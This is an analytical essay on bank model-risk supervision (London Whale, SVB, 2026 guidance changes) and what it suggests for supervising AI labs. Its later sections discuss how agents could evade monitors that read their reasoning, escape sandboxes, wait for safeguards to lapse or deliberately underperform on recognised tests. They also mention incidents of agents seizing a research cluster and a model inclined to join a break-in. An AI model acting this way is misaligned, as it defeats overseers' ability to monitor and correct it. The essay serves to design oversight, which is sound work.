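The OCC was the main supervisor of the Chief Investment Office, because the office invested the deposits of JPMorgan's nationally chartered banks. The OCC kept about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan. In March 2013 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report on the case, which criticised the examiners as well as the bank.

The examiners had some of the important facts in time. JPMorgan's regular risk reports to the OCC disclosed that VaR had breached its limits in January and that a new model would greatly lower VaR. The subcommittee found that the OCC did not investigate the breaches or question the new model. On January 31, the day after the model changed, the office's chief financial officer, John Wilmot, told examiners at a routine quarterly meeting that its risk-weighted assets would fall from $70 billion to $40 billion during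 2012. The managers' plan and the model's figure were both reassuring, but the positions were growing quickly.

Regulators also had less information than they were entitled to. From late January to March, JPMorgan failed to send monthly reports that included the office's performance and the results of its price checks, and the OCC did not ask for them. The OCC had assigned none of its London staff to examine the office there and apparently never asked the British regulator for help. The office's London managers met the British regulator on April 10 but did not disclose that losses for the year would pass $1 billion that day.

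The newspaper articles surprised the regulators. OCC examiners met Drew on April 9, and the next day the bank sent them an incomplete list of its derivatives that gave no profits or losses. A 13-page presentation followed on April 16. On May 4, Braunstein and Hogan finally telephoned the examiner in charge to say that the portfolio had lost another $1.6 billion since the end of March.

JPMorgan does not seem to have needed the examiners' approval to change the model. Supervisors have to approve a model that sets a bank's capital requirement, but Zeissler and colleagues describe this one as a model for financial reporting, and the only approval in their timeline is JPMorgan's own. The Senate subcommittee recommended that banks be required to tell their regulator about any new model that materially lowers the apparent risk of derivatives trading, and that regulators look for signs of manipulation.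 The duty to investigate is the more useful part of the recommendation, because the OCC had effectively been notified in this case, so a notice requirement alone would have achieved little.

American and British regulators fined JPMorgan a total of $1.02 billion in autumn 2013. McNamara and colleagues report that in 2014 the OCC announced a major expansion of its modelling work, including its own models to check those of the banks, and that its team of quantitative economists had grown from 31 to 53. An unnamed Treasury official thought this a waste of time, partly because the government's modellers had less experience than the banks'. They may have had less, but asking why the measured risk had halved in a day would not have required much experience.

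### The looser guidance of 2026

On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined the other two agencies in issuing it. The three agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. They wanted each bank to adapt its checks to its size and to the risk of each model, instead of following one standard.

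The agencies keep most of the principles. Banks should still examine a model's conceptual soundness, analyse its outcomes and monitor it in use. The agencies also keep effective challenge, and still require much the same expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The differences are in how firmly they ask for these things.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All banks the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
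| What counts as a model | Any method that applies theory to produce quantitative estimates | Only complex methods; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as common industry practice |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit |
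| Failure to follow it | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Not in itself a ground for supervisory criticism |

The last row is the most striking, but it changes less than it seems to. The agencies base it on general rules, adopted in 2021, under which none of their guidance is binding. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices". Under SR 11-7, an examiner who found that a bank had skipped its annual reviews could cite the guidance and ask for them. Now the examiner has to argue that skipping them is unsafe, which is much harder before the bank has lost money.

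The change can reasonably be defended, because a large bank may have hundreds of models, and a team that spends its time on yearly paperwork for harmless ones has less time for those that matter. The Federal Reserve asks banks to judge a model's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it, and it counts models that manage financial risk among the more important. JPMorgan's VaR model would have ranked high on both measures. But each bank judges its own models, and JPMorgan's judgement was at fault in early 2012.

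SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validating it if it has to, for instance because of "an urgent business need". The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider extra controls, such as closer monitoring or limits on its use. This is sensible when, for example, a sudden change in the market has made the old model useless. However, the Chief Investment Office also had a need that it considered urgent in January 2012. The guidance does not define urgency or set a deadline for the validation, so a unit under pressure could claim urgency too easily and use an unvalidated model for a long time.

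SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI, such as a neural network that estimates the chance of default, but not an agent that reads loan applications and writes recommendations. If a bank used an agent to write the code for a new VaR model, its validators would have to check the VaR model, but the guidance has no instructions for checking the agent. The agencies leave that to the bank's own risk management, so the supervisors with the longest experience of validation have not yet said how it should work for the kind of model that AI labs use internally.

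Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own model risk principles in 2023 as SS1/23, and they took effect in May 2024. They cover much the same ground as SR 11-7, but apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Both American definitions of a model require the output to be a number, but the British definition also includes methods with qualitative output, so it could cover a written recommendation from an AI agent.

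## What does a bank examiner's access achieve, and when has it failed?

Bank examiners have far more authority than the evaluators now working inside AI labs. They can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff, and there is fairly good evidence that their attention makes banks safer. But examiners missed the warning signs of the London Whale losses. In other cases, they have seen serious weaknesses develop and failed to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved criticisms from its supervisors.

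### What an examiner can find

A bank can follow every rule and still be dangerous. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo explains that an environmental regulator can measure what comes out of a chimney, but nobody can directly measure a bank's chance of failing. Bank regulators instead set limits on things they can measure, such as capital, and banks adapt to the limits.

Under the first Basel rules, a bank did not have to hold capital against a promise to lend that lasted up to a year, so many banks made promises lasting just under a year. Regulators later closed that gap. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" credit lines while informally promising customers to honour them. Banks don't formally report these lines, so a supervisor needs to be inside the bank to notice them.

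Each of the largest banks has a dedicated team of examiners. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American banks. The team reads the bank's internal risk reports, some of them daily, and meets regularly with its managers. Over time the examiners learn how the bank works and whom to ask. American examiners often have desks in the bank's offices, while British supervisors mostly work from their own. Tarullo cites a study by Kandrac and Schlusche that found on-site examination more effective.

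### From a question to an order

Suppose examiners notice that a bank has doubled its lending on office buildings in a year. They might first ask managers how staff valued the buildings. If the answer worries them, they can examine a sample of loan files. If the files contain outdated valuations, the examiners can send the bank a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that it should fix the problem. A more serious version calls for immediate action. Neither notice carries an immediate penalty, but examiners will check whether the bank has responded.

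If the bank does too little, examiners can lower its rating. American supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on six subjects that include capital, management and liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it). The ratings are confidential, but a bank with a poor one pays more for deposit insurance and needs permission to change its directors or senior managers. Regulators can also limit its growth by refusing to let it merge with another bank.

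The next step is usually a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that lists the problems the bank must fix. After that, the agency can issue a legally binding cease-and-desist order, impose fines or remove managers. In the worst cases, regulators can close the bank or end its deposit insurance.

Supervisors did not always have these intermediate steps. In the nineteenth century, the OCC could demand that a reckless bank change its ways, but its main legal remedy was to close the bank, which it could do only if the bank had also broken a statutory requirement. Closing a bank over a modest breach would have deprived local businesses of credit, so the OCC often held back. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and extended the power to impose fines in 1978. Examiners can now act before a problem becomes an emergency, but they need their superiors' agreement for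 the more serious steps, and getting it takes time.

### Why banks can show examiners their secrets

Banks must let examiners see their proprietary models, customer records and trading positions. Examiners also depend on candid answers, and a bank that expected leaks would volunteer as little as possible. The agencies therefore treat what they learn, and what they write about it, as confidential supervisory information. Under the OCC's proposed definition, this includes examination reports, letters to the bank and internal agency memos. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority also commits a crime, and faces up to a year in prison and mandatory removal from the job.

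The secrecy also applies to banks, which have generally needed their regulator's permission to share such information with outsiders. Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) describes proposals by the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to drop that requirement in some circumstances.

Legal protection doesn't help much if someone hacks the regulator. In July 2026 the agencies promised to send and store less of the most sensitive material, and to review it at the bank where possible (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). An examiner could study a model on the bank's own computers without taking a copy. The agencies also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromised their data. That promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce, whereas a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours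 (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

Confidentiality also hides examiners' mistakes. As Tarullo notes, a bank that thinks an examiner is too strict can complain to senior officials or a friendly member of Congress. If an examiner is too lenient, the bank has no reason to complain, and outsiders usually don't find out until the bank fails.

### Evidence that attention helps

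Supervisors spend more time on banks that are large, complicated or already in trouble, so researchers can't learn much about the effects of supervision by simply comparing closely supervised banks with others. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) instead matches the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts with similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. The Federal Reserve's records of supervisors' working hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A bank with $30 billion in assets might be the largest in one district but only the tenth largest in another.

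The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and their performance fell less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Because a bank's rank depends partly on which other banks happen to be nearby, this is good evidence that supervision can reduce risk at a modest cost. However, in a summary of the work, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported that the banks' shares were less risky but had correspondingly lower returns.

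The result also depends on who examines the bank and when. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), studied banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners tended to give the same banks lower ratings than state examiners did. Because the schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, the gap probably reflects a difference in strictness. Tarullo also cites work by Beyhaghi and colleagues, who found, using confidential data, that examiners become stricter after a crisis and more permissive in a boom, when banks are probably making their worst loans.

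Tarullo accepts that supervision has made banks safer on the whole, but he doubts that these studies show it is effective enough. A study of average banks provides little evidence about whether examiners will stop a rare disaster. In spring 2023, three of the 30 largest American banks failed within about two months.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised many of the banks at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong, as Beim (2014) later told the Senate. Beim and a team of New York Fed staff wrote a confidential report that later became public.

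Some of the people interviewed for Beim's report on the New York Fed thought that supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference". PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes the report's conclusion that this made supervisors less aggressive in finding problems and in following up. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim says that senior officials asked him to remove this remark but gave no argument for doing so, and that he refused.

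According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, the report found that the examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their work and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help. This was understandable, since an examiner who needs a trader to explain a complicated position will probably learn more from a friendly conversation than a hostile one. But the extra information is of little use if the examiner never presses the bank to change anything.

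The report is better evidence about the culture of the New York Fed than about the causes of the crisis. The people who criticized deference in it spoke after the banks had failed, and Tarullo notes that most observers blame outdated rules and the banks' own risk management more than supervision. A separate internal Federal Reserve review did find that supervisors had not given a comprehensive picture of large firms' vulnerabilities. This suggests some of them did not understand the danger well enough to confront anyone about it.

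### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB held deposits for technology start-ups and invested much of the money in long-term government-backed bonds. Such bonds carry almost no risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. SVB's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. Rates rose far more than that in 2022. At the end of the year, SVB reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

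SVB's reported capital was still well above the minimum, because the rules let all but the largest banks leave out losses on bonds until they sold them. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to take their money out quickly. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected withdrawals of another $100 billion on March 10, the day regulators closed it.

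The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own conduct and published many of the documents. They record in unusual detail what examiners knew and did.

| When | What examiners knew | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | SVB had weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk | Gave advice, but no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Its management of liquidity had basic faults | Issued six findings |
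| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were weak | Issued three findings that called for immediate action |
| July 2022 | It failed its own test of whether it had enough cash for a crisis | Accepted that the shortfall was "operational" |
| August 2022 | Its governance was deficient | Lowered its rating for the first time since at least 2017 and planned a memorandum of understanding |
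| November 2022 | Its interest rate model was unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent senior officials a memo about SVB's exposure to a recession |
| March 2023 | Depositors were fleeing | Closed the bank, with the memorandum still in draft |

Examiners did not look closely enough at some things at SVB, partly because too few people were looking. Access was not the main problem, since even outside analysts knew about the bank's large bond holdings. SVB's assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The hours that supervisors spent on the bank fell from 2017 to 2019 and did not increase until 2021, when the Federal Reserve moved it into the programme for large banks. The team then grew from about eight people to 20. Supervisors did not regard interest rates as a major risk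 at SVB until late 2022, so they had not examined that risk thoroughly.

Examiners also misunderstood some of what they saw. They took comfort from the safety of government-backed bonds and overlooked how much their price could fall. A standard measure classed most of SVB's deposits as stable, although they came from a small group of connected companies that could all withdraw their money at once. Examiners could also have taken a change to SVB's risk model more seriously. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that in April 2022, when the model showed too much interest rate risk, the bank changed its assumptions about how long depositors would stay. SVB later made its liquidity test less conservative too. JPMorgan had adopted a more favourable model in similar circumstances ten years earlier, and Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning than SVB's model change.

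The failure to act is the easiest to document. In autumn 2021 the new team considered rating SVB's governance as deficient. The team and senior staff decided they lacked enough evidence, because other examiners had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. Staff told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. The broader memorandum planned in August 2022 needed contributions from several offices and a state regulator, some of which wanted to wait for further examinations. Seven months later, SVB still had not received it.

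Earlier action might not have saved SVB. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says that even stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The reviewers also knew that the bank had failed, so some decisions that looked reasonable in 2021 look worse in their account. Even so, 16 months before the bank ran out of cash, examiners had identified basic faults in how it managed liquidity.

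### Capture through jobs and through outlook

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees. Examiners might go easy on a bank because they hope it will hire them. The economist Edward Kane made a related argument about the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. He thought supervisors kept failing lenders open so that they could leave government for better-paid jobs before the failures damaged their reputations. The delays increased the cost to taxpayers.

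There is less evidence that examiners go easy on banks in exchange for jobs. Tarullo cites a 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly because they need people who understand new or stricter rules. If so, examiners improve their chances of a good job by being rigorous. American law still requires some senior examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. This is a sensible precaution against the most obvious conflicts, but it has no effect on examiners who never intend to leave.

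Examiners can also come to share the bankers' point of view, because they spend years in the same building and rely on the same people for explanations. The Beim report supports this, but its evidence is mostly what staff said about their colleagues. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner, Carmen Segarra, released secret recordings of meetings about Goldman Sachs. At a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a senator said that reports from former employees suggested it was "back to business as usual" there. It is hard to estimate from such testimony how common the problem is.

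Agencies usually try to prevent capture by rotating examiners to a different bank every few years. A new examiner has fewer friends at the bank but also knows less about it. SVB's change of examiners in 2021 illustrates this drawback, although it wasn't meant to prevent capture. The new team took a long time to make its first assessments and hesitated to contradict the previous team. Instead of rotating examiners, regulators could move them out of banks' offices, but might then learn less. Bloomberg News reports that the first Trump administration dropped a plan to limit banks' influence over their examiners.

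Neither kind of capture explains SVB very well. The Federal Reserve's account describes examiners who had found serious faults but were unsure whether their own superiors would back them. It contains little sign that they liked the bankers too much or wanted jobs like theirs.

### Is supervision fit for purpose?

Tarullo thinks this relationship between examiners and their superiors is the least appreciated weakness of supervision. Agency leaders can't follow what hundreds of examiners do, so they give the examiners a list of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, but one who drops an item to pursue an odd new risk could be wrong and annoy the leadership, and could still be blamed if the neglected item causes trouble. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether they worry more about missing the cause of a future failure than about displeasing their superiors.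 They generally answer that a failure is unlikely, whereas upsetting those superiors has immediate consequences. Strict leaders may therefore leave examiners no time to look for anything unexpected by adding too many priorities.

Politics makes it harder for regulators to restrain risky lending, because few voters want their bank to lend less in good times. In 2006 regulators proposed guidance to restrain such lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with large losses on these loans.

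Tarullo concludes that supervision does good but fails too often for bank regulation to rely on it as heavily as it does, and that significant change is needed. He doubts that minor reforms would be enough, although deadlines for deciding on examiners' requests to escalate a concern would help. He also rejects abolishing supervision and raising capital requirements to compensate, because the increase would have to be so large that it would severely restrict lending or push it to unregulated firms. His most hopeful suggestion, which he admits is speculative, is to have an AI model look for unusual patterns in banks' data and make supervisors record how they dealt with each one. Raising a warning would then no longer depend on an examiner's courage, and examiners would need a reason to ignore one.

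Banks, by contrast, argue that examiners use their discretion to impose requirements that no legislature or public rule has approved, and that secrecy makes those requirements hard to challenge. For example, an examiner might insist that a bank copy a rival's "best practice" when the bank's own method works just as well. Tarullo accepts that this happens. In 2023 testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued that SVB's failure showed that examiners need to focus on core financial risks, not simply be tougher.

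SVB's 31 open findings give this argument some support. Only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates, the risks that destroyed the bank, while 15 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Examiners also paid more attention to how SVB managed its liquidity than to how much cash it could raise. However, demands for proof caused more of the delay than distraction did, so a higher standard of proof would probably have made the outcome worse.

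### The changes of 2025 and 2026

American regulators have largely adopted the banks' view. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule that directs examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The version they proposed in October 2025 would generally have treated a practice as "unsafe or unsound" only if continuing it was likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances. The agencies also want examiners to spend less time on process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has followed the same approach, and in October 2025 it announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30%.

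The new approach might have led examiners to SVB's bond losses sooner in 2022. But it would have made their November 2021 findings harder to justify, because the bank was growing and profitable and the faults were mostly in its processes. The Federal Reserve has also changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" despite deficient governance, provided its capital and liquidity ratings are satisfactory. SVB had that combination of ratings in August 2022, and under the old system it lost its "well managed" status and faced a presumption of enforcement action.

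Bank supervision may change further. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. A similar change in 2018 delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to cover the OCC and the FDIC, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve. That would make it harder for the two agencies' leaders to resist a president who wants more lending before an election.

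Regulators have told examiners to pay less attention to "process". Tarullo points out that the public has no way of knowing whether this applies to checks on how banks validate the in-house risk models that set their capital requirements.

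## Which lessons from bank models apply to AI labs?

A bank's risk model measures the risk in its loans and trades, whereas an AI model deployed inside a lab is itself a source of risk. Switching off an internal agent would remove most of the danger from it, but a bank that switched off its risk model would only know less about loans and trades that were as dangerous as before. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), which studies threats to the financial system, warns supervisors against believing that AI is "close enough" to conventional models or software to fit the existing frameworks.

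A lab's own risk assessment is the closer counterpart of a bank's risk model. It consists of the tests and arguments the lab relies on to judge whether an AI model is safe to use. Anthropic's August risk report is one example.

| In a bank | In an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Loans and trades that could lose money | AI agents that could do harm |
| A risk model that estimates the losses | A risk assessment that estimates the harm |
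| Capital | Monitoring, limits on permissions and other safeguards |
| A low estimate reduces the capital requirement | A low estimate lets the lab use the model sooner and more freely |

Bank capital covers a loss whatever caused it, so it protects depositors even from dangers that nobody at the bank foresaw. AI safeguards, however, work only against certain kinds of failure. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning is little use if the agent can plan without writing anything down. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows many ideas from bank regulation but points out that central banks can lend to the whole financial system if capital runs out, while nothing comparable exists for a misaligned model that has spread. An error in a lab's assessment could therefore be harder to recover from than an error in a bank's.

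### Approval and validation

Drug regulators approve a product after the company has tested it to a minimum standard. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell see several reasons why this approach might suit frontier AI badly if regulators applied it simplistically. It is especially awkward for an internal model, because there is no sale to approve and the lab may have retrained the model before officials finish their review.

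Bank supervisors approve the method a bank uses to estimate risk, not each loan. The bank can then make thousands of loans, with a capital requirement that depends on the estimates. An AI supervisor could likewise approve a lab's method of assessing its models and let the results determine what each model may do. If the assessment showed that an agent could not evade its monitors, the lab might be allowed to run it overnight unattended. Otherwise, a person would have to watch it. The lab would not need permission for every new version, but supervision would depend heavily on the method being sound. In banking, approved methods often understated risk, even though financial losses are easier to measure than harm from AI.

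Validators would also have to concentrate on the assessment, because they can't inspect an AI model the way they would a simple bank model. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, describe a typical bank scorecard as a short list of factors people could understand, with weights that stayed fixed for a period. An opinion piece from the office of US Rep. Liccardo argues that testing can achieve only so much because neural networks are opaque, and even the labs can't predict or explain every outcome.

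That is a good reason to doubt any certificate that a model is safe, but validators can check an argument without being able to read the network. Suppose a lab concludes from 200 failed attempts that an agent cannot escape from a sandbox. A validator can ask whether the agent had the same tools and as much time as in daily work, and whether anyone had trained it to try hard. METR's reviewers did this kind of work when they judged that Anthropic's evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. They had the skill to challenge the lab, but effective challenge also requires the standing to get something changed, which no outside reviewer of a lab yet has.

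Validators of a lab's assessment would face a problem that has no real parallel in banking. An internal AI model may write safety tests, grade the answers and monitor other agents, whereas a loan plays no part in calculating a bank's VaR. In another article, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a chain in which supervisors try to control banks and banks must control their AI. In a lab, validators would need to know whether the model being assessed, or a closely related one, had helped produce the evidence of its safety.

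### Keeping an inventory

A bank's inventory lists each risk model with its purpose and owner. A lab's inventory would have to list deployments, because the same AI model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another. Each entry could record the model's version, tools, permissions, safeguards and monitoring. A complete inventory should have shown that the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in lacked monitoring.

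Labs may find it easier than banks do to keep an inventory of their models. A trader's spreadsheet can sit unnoticed on one computer, but a frontier model needs large shared computers that log who uses them, so a lab could generate much of the inventory automatically. It would have to, because agents change too often for staff to update the inventory by hand. An inventory needs less adaptation than any other bank tool, but examiners can use it only to decide where to look.

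### Backtesting when failures are rare

A bank's trading produces about 250 daily results a year, enough to give a supervisor some idea of whether the bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model is sound. A lab's most important prediction is that its models will not cause a catastrophe, and there are almost no outcomes to test that prediction against.

Suppose five labs each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in any given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that ten years pass without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% confident that each lab's yearly risk was no higher than 1%, a supervisor would need about 300 combined years of operation without a catastrophe. Five labs would take 60 years to accumulate that record, and by then the models used in the early years would no longer be in use.

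A clean record also does little to distinguish a careful lab from a careless one. If the careful lab's risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year and the careless lab's is 2%, their chances of getting through five years without one are 99.5% and 90.4%. The Basel Committee's backtest was weak but far more informative, because a sound model was twice as likely to stay in the green zone for a year as a model that covered only 98% of days.

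Labs do make other predictions that a supervisor could backtest within months. A lab might forecast how well its next model will do on a hacking test, how many serious alerts its monitors will raise, or whether outside testers will get past a new safeguard. If it made 40 such forecasts with 90% confidence in each, about four should be wrong. If the forecasts were independent, there would be less than a 2% chance of nine or more errors from bad luck alone. A lab that kept failing this test would lose some credibility on larger questions. Passing would prove less, because a lab can be good at forecasting test scores and still be wrong about a danger it has never observed.

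### Planted attacks, near-misses and incident counts

Supervisors can count the failures that might lead to a catastrophe, even though catastrophes themselves are too rare to count. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that compares AI with banking and nuclear power, mentions core damage frequency, the nuclear industry's main measure of risk, which estimates how often an accident would damage a reactor's core. Engineers calculate it largely from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts that break often enough to count. An AI supervisor could similarly ask how often agents attempt something forbidden, how often the monitors miss it and how often staff fail to respond in time.

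Staff or outside testers can measure how well a lab's monitors work by planting attacks. They have an agent attempt something forbidden, such as copying secret files, and check whether anyone notices. An AI model that monitors a lab's agents is the lab's closest equivalent to a bank risk model, because it measures a danger that comes from something other than itself. The bank's backtest therefore works here with little change. If the lab claims that a monitor catches 99% of attacks, testers can plant 250 and count the misses. Like 250 days of trading, 250 attacks would often be too few to tell a monitor that meets the claim from one that catches only 98%. Unlike a bank supervisor, the testers can plant 2,500 attacks and get a much clearer answer.

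The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of, and a more capable model may find others. A lab can also train its monitor on the planted cases until it catches those and little else. Replaying real incidents helps to cover attacks the testers did not think of. In a replay of the Hugging Face attack, an Anthropic model was strongly inclined to join in, although the company's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment.

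Combining the separate measurements is riskier still. Suppose agents make 50 serious attempts a year and each of two monitors catches 80% of them. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4% of attempts, or two a year. If they make the same mistakes, because both read the same misleading reasoning, they will miss ten. Banks face this problem when they assume that losses on different trades won't coincide. The problem may be worse in a lab, because a scheming agent, unlike a faulty valve, might wait until the backup is out of service.

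Near-misses such as the Hugging Face break-in can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. But a lab could learn to prevent clumsy cheating of that kind and still know little about how a model with a secret plan would behave.

Incident counts are easy to misread. If a lab has 100 incidents one year and detects 30% of them, it will report 30. If it has 50 the next year but detects 90%, it will report 45, and outsiders will think it has become more dangerous. Penalising labs for each reported incident would also give them a reason to look less hard. A bank's losses eventually show up in its cash even if its traders don't report them, but an AI incident may remain in a file no one has read, as Anthropic's January case did for months.

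Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately did worse on evaluations they recognised. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running 10,000 tests would make them confident that the rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, which is still too low by a factor of about five. Banks don't have this problem when they backtest a model, because backtesting doesn't affect the market prices it uses. Records of a model's ordinary work are less vulnerable to this problem than tests are, which is one advantage of studying a model that a lab already uses every day.

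Central banks also use stress tests to check whether banks could survive a severe downturn, as the researcher Nathan Barnard describes on Aaron's informal podcast. These tests can cover disasters that have not happened yet, and they do not require an estimate of how likely the disaster is. A lab could likewise assume that its best internal model was hostile and test whether its safeguards would hold. This seems more promising than trying to estimate the chance of hostility, but it depends on imagining a bad enough case, which the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to do.

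### The use test, material changes and the fallback

Under the use test, a bank has to base its own decisions on the estimates it gives its supervisor. A similar test for AI labs would require a lab to base its decisions about agents' permissions and monitoring on the assessment it gives officials. An examiner could ask for an example of a worrying result that led staff to delay a model or take away one of its tools. If the lab had no example after a year, there might have been no worrying results, or staff might not be using the assessment. Officials would also need the same evidence as the lab's managers, including anything the lab leaves out of its public reports.

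The incentive behind the use test is weaker in a lab. A bank that underestimates its borrowers' risk makes bad loans and loses its own money. A lab also suffers if an agent damages its systems, as OpenAI did when agents took control of one of its research clusters. But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people, and the lab may never find out that it had underestimated the chance of one.

Rules on material changes are harder to adapt because EU regulators measure a change by how much it reduces a bank's capital requirement, and AI has no equivalent measure. An AI rule would have to rely on cruder signs, such as further training, a new tool, wider permissions or the removal of a safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes requiring developers to report material changes in how far they have automated AI research. The European requirement to group similar small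 changes together would be valuable in a lab, where an agent can gain a great deal of power in a few months through small steps. The two months' notice that the European rules require would be too long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after at least six weeks of internal use, so the notice period could have lasted longer than that whole stage.

A bank that loses permission to use its model can use the standard formula instead, so a supervisor can refuse a bad model without closing the bank. A lab's fallback could be a standard set of restrictions, such as cutting off the agent's internet access, removing its power to start training runs, and having a person review every change it makes to code. The lab could also go back to the last model whose assessment the supervisor had accepted, much as JPMorgan returned to its old VaR model in May 2012.

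Mehta wants a standard method of scoring how much autonomy and reach a model has, partly because banks have gamed their own estimates. The lab would disclose its own score beside the standard one, and auditors could investigate a large gap. Regulators based the standard formulas for banks on long experience of loan losses. Nobody yet knows how much each restriction on an agent reduces the risk, so officials would have to rely on judgement and lean towards caution. They would probably hesitate to impose restrictions severe enough to stop a lab's research, as American bank supervisors hesitated to act when their main remedy was closing the bank.

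### Examiners inside a lab

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that AI supervisors should see whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, including agents' written reasoning, logs and helpful-only models. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive. Examiners would do most of this work remotely, but would go to the lab's offices when they need to study the inside of a model, so that they don't have to keep a copy of the weights. Research on banks suggests that on-site examination works better, but being on site may help AI examiners less than bank examiners, because much of what an AI agent does is already logged.

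The larger difficulty is the volume of those logs. Even with dozens of staff, supervisors depend on the company to select and organise what they read. A third article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that bank examinations are too labour-intensive and rigid for a rapidly changing world. It recommends automated monitoring for routine items, continuous review of the bank's own risk reports, and full examinations for the most serious issues. A lab could send its most serious monitoring alerts to officials automatically. If OpenAI had been doing this on June 27, somebody outside the company might have asked why the test was continuing, but officials would still have learned nothing about unmonitored agents.

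### Fewer firms and faster change

The small number of companies at the AI frontier makes them easier to supervise closely. The United States has three to six of them, by the essay's count, compared with eight bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's most intensive supervision and 54 nuclear power plants. A team of 20 examiners for each AI company would need at most 120 people. The companies could pay for them through fees, as regulated firms usually do in finance. The small number is also a drawback, because researchers discovered much of the bias in bank models by comparing many banks, and a comparison of five labs would reveal far less.

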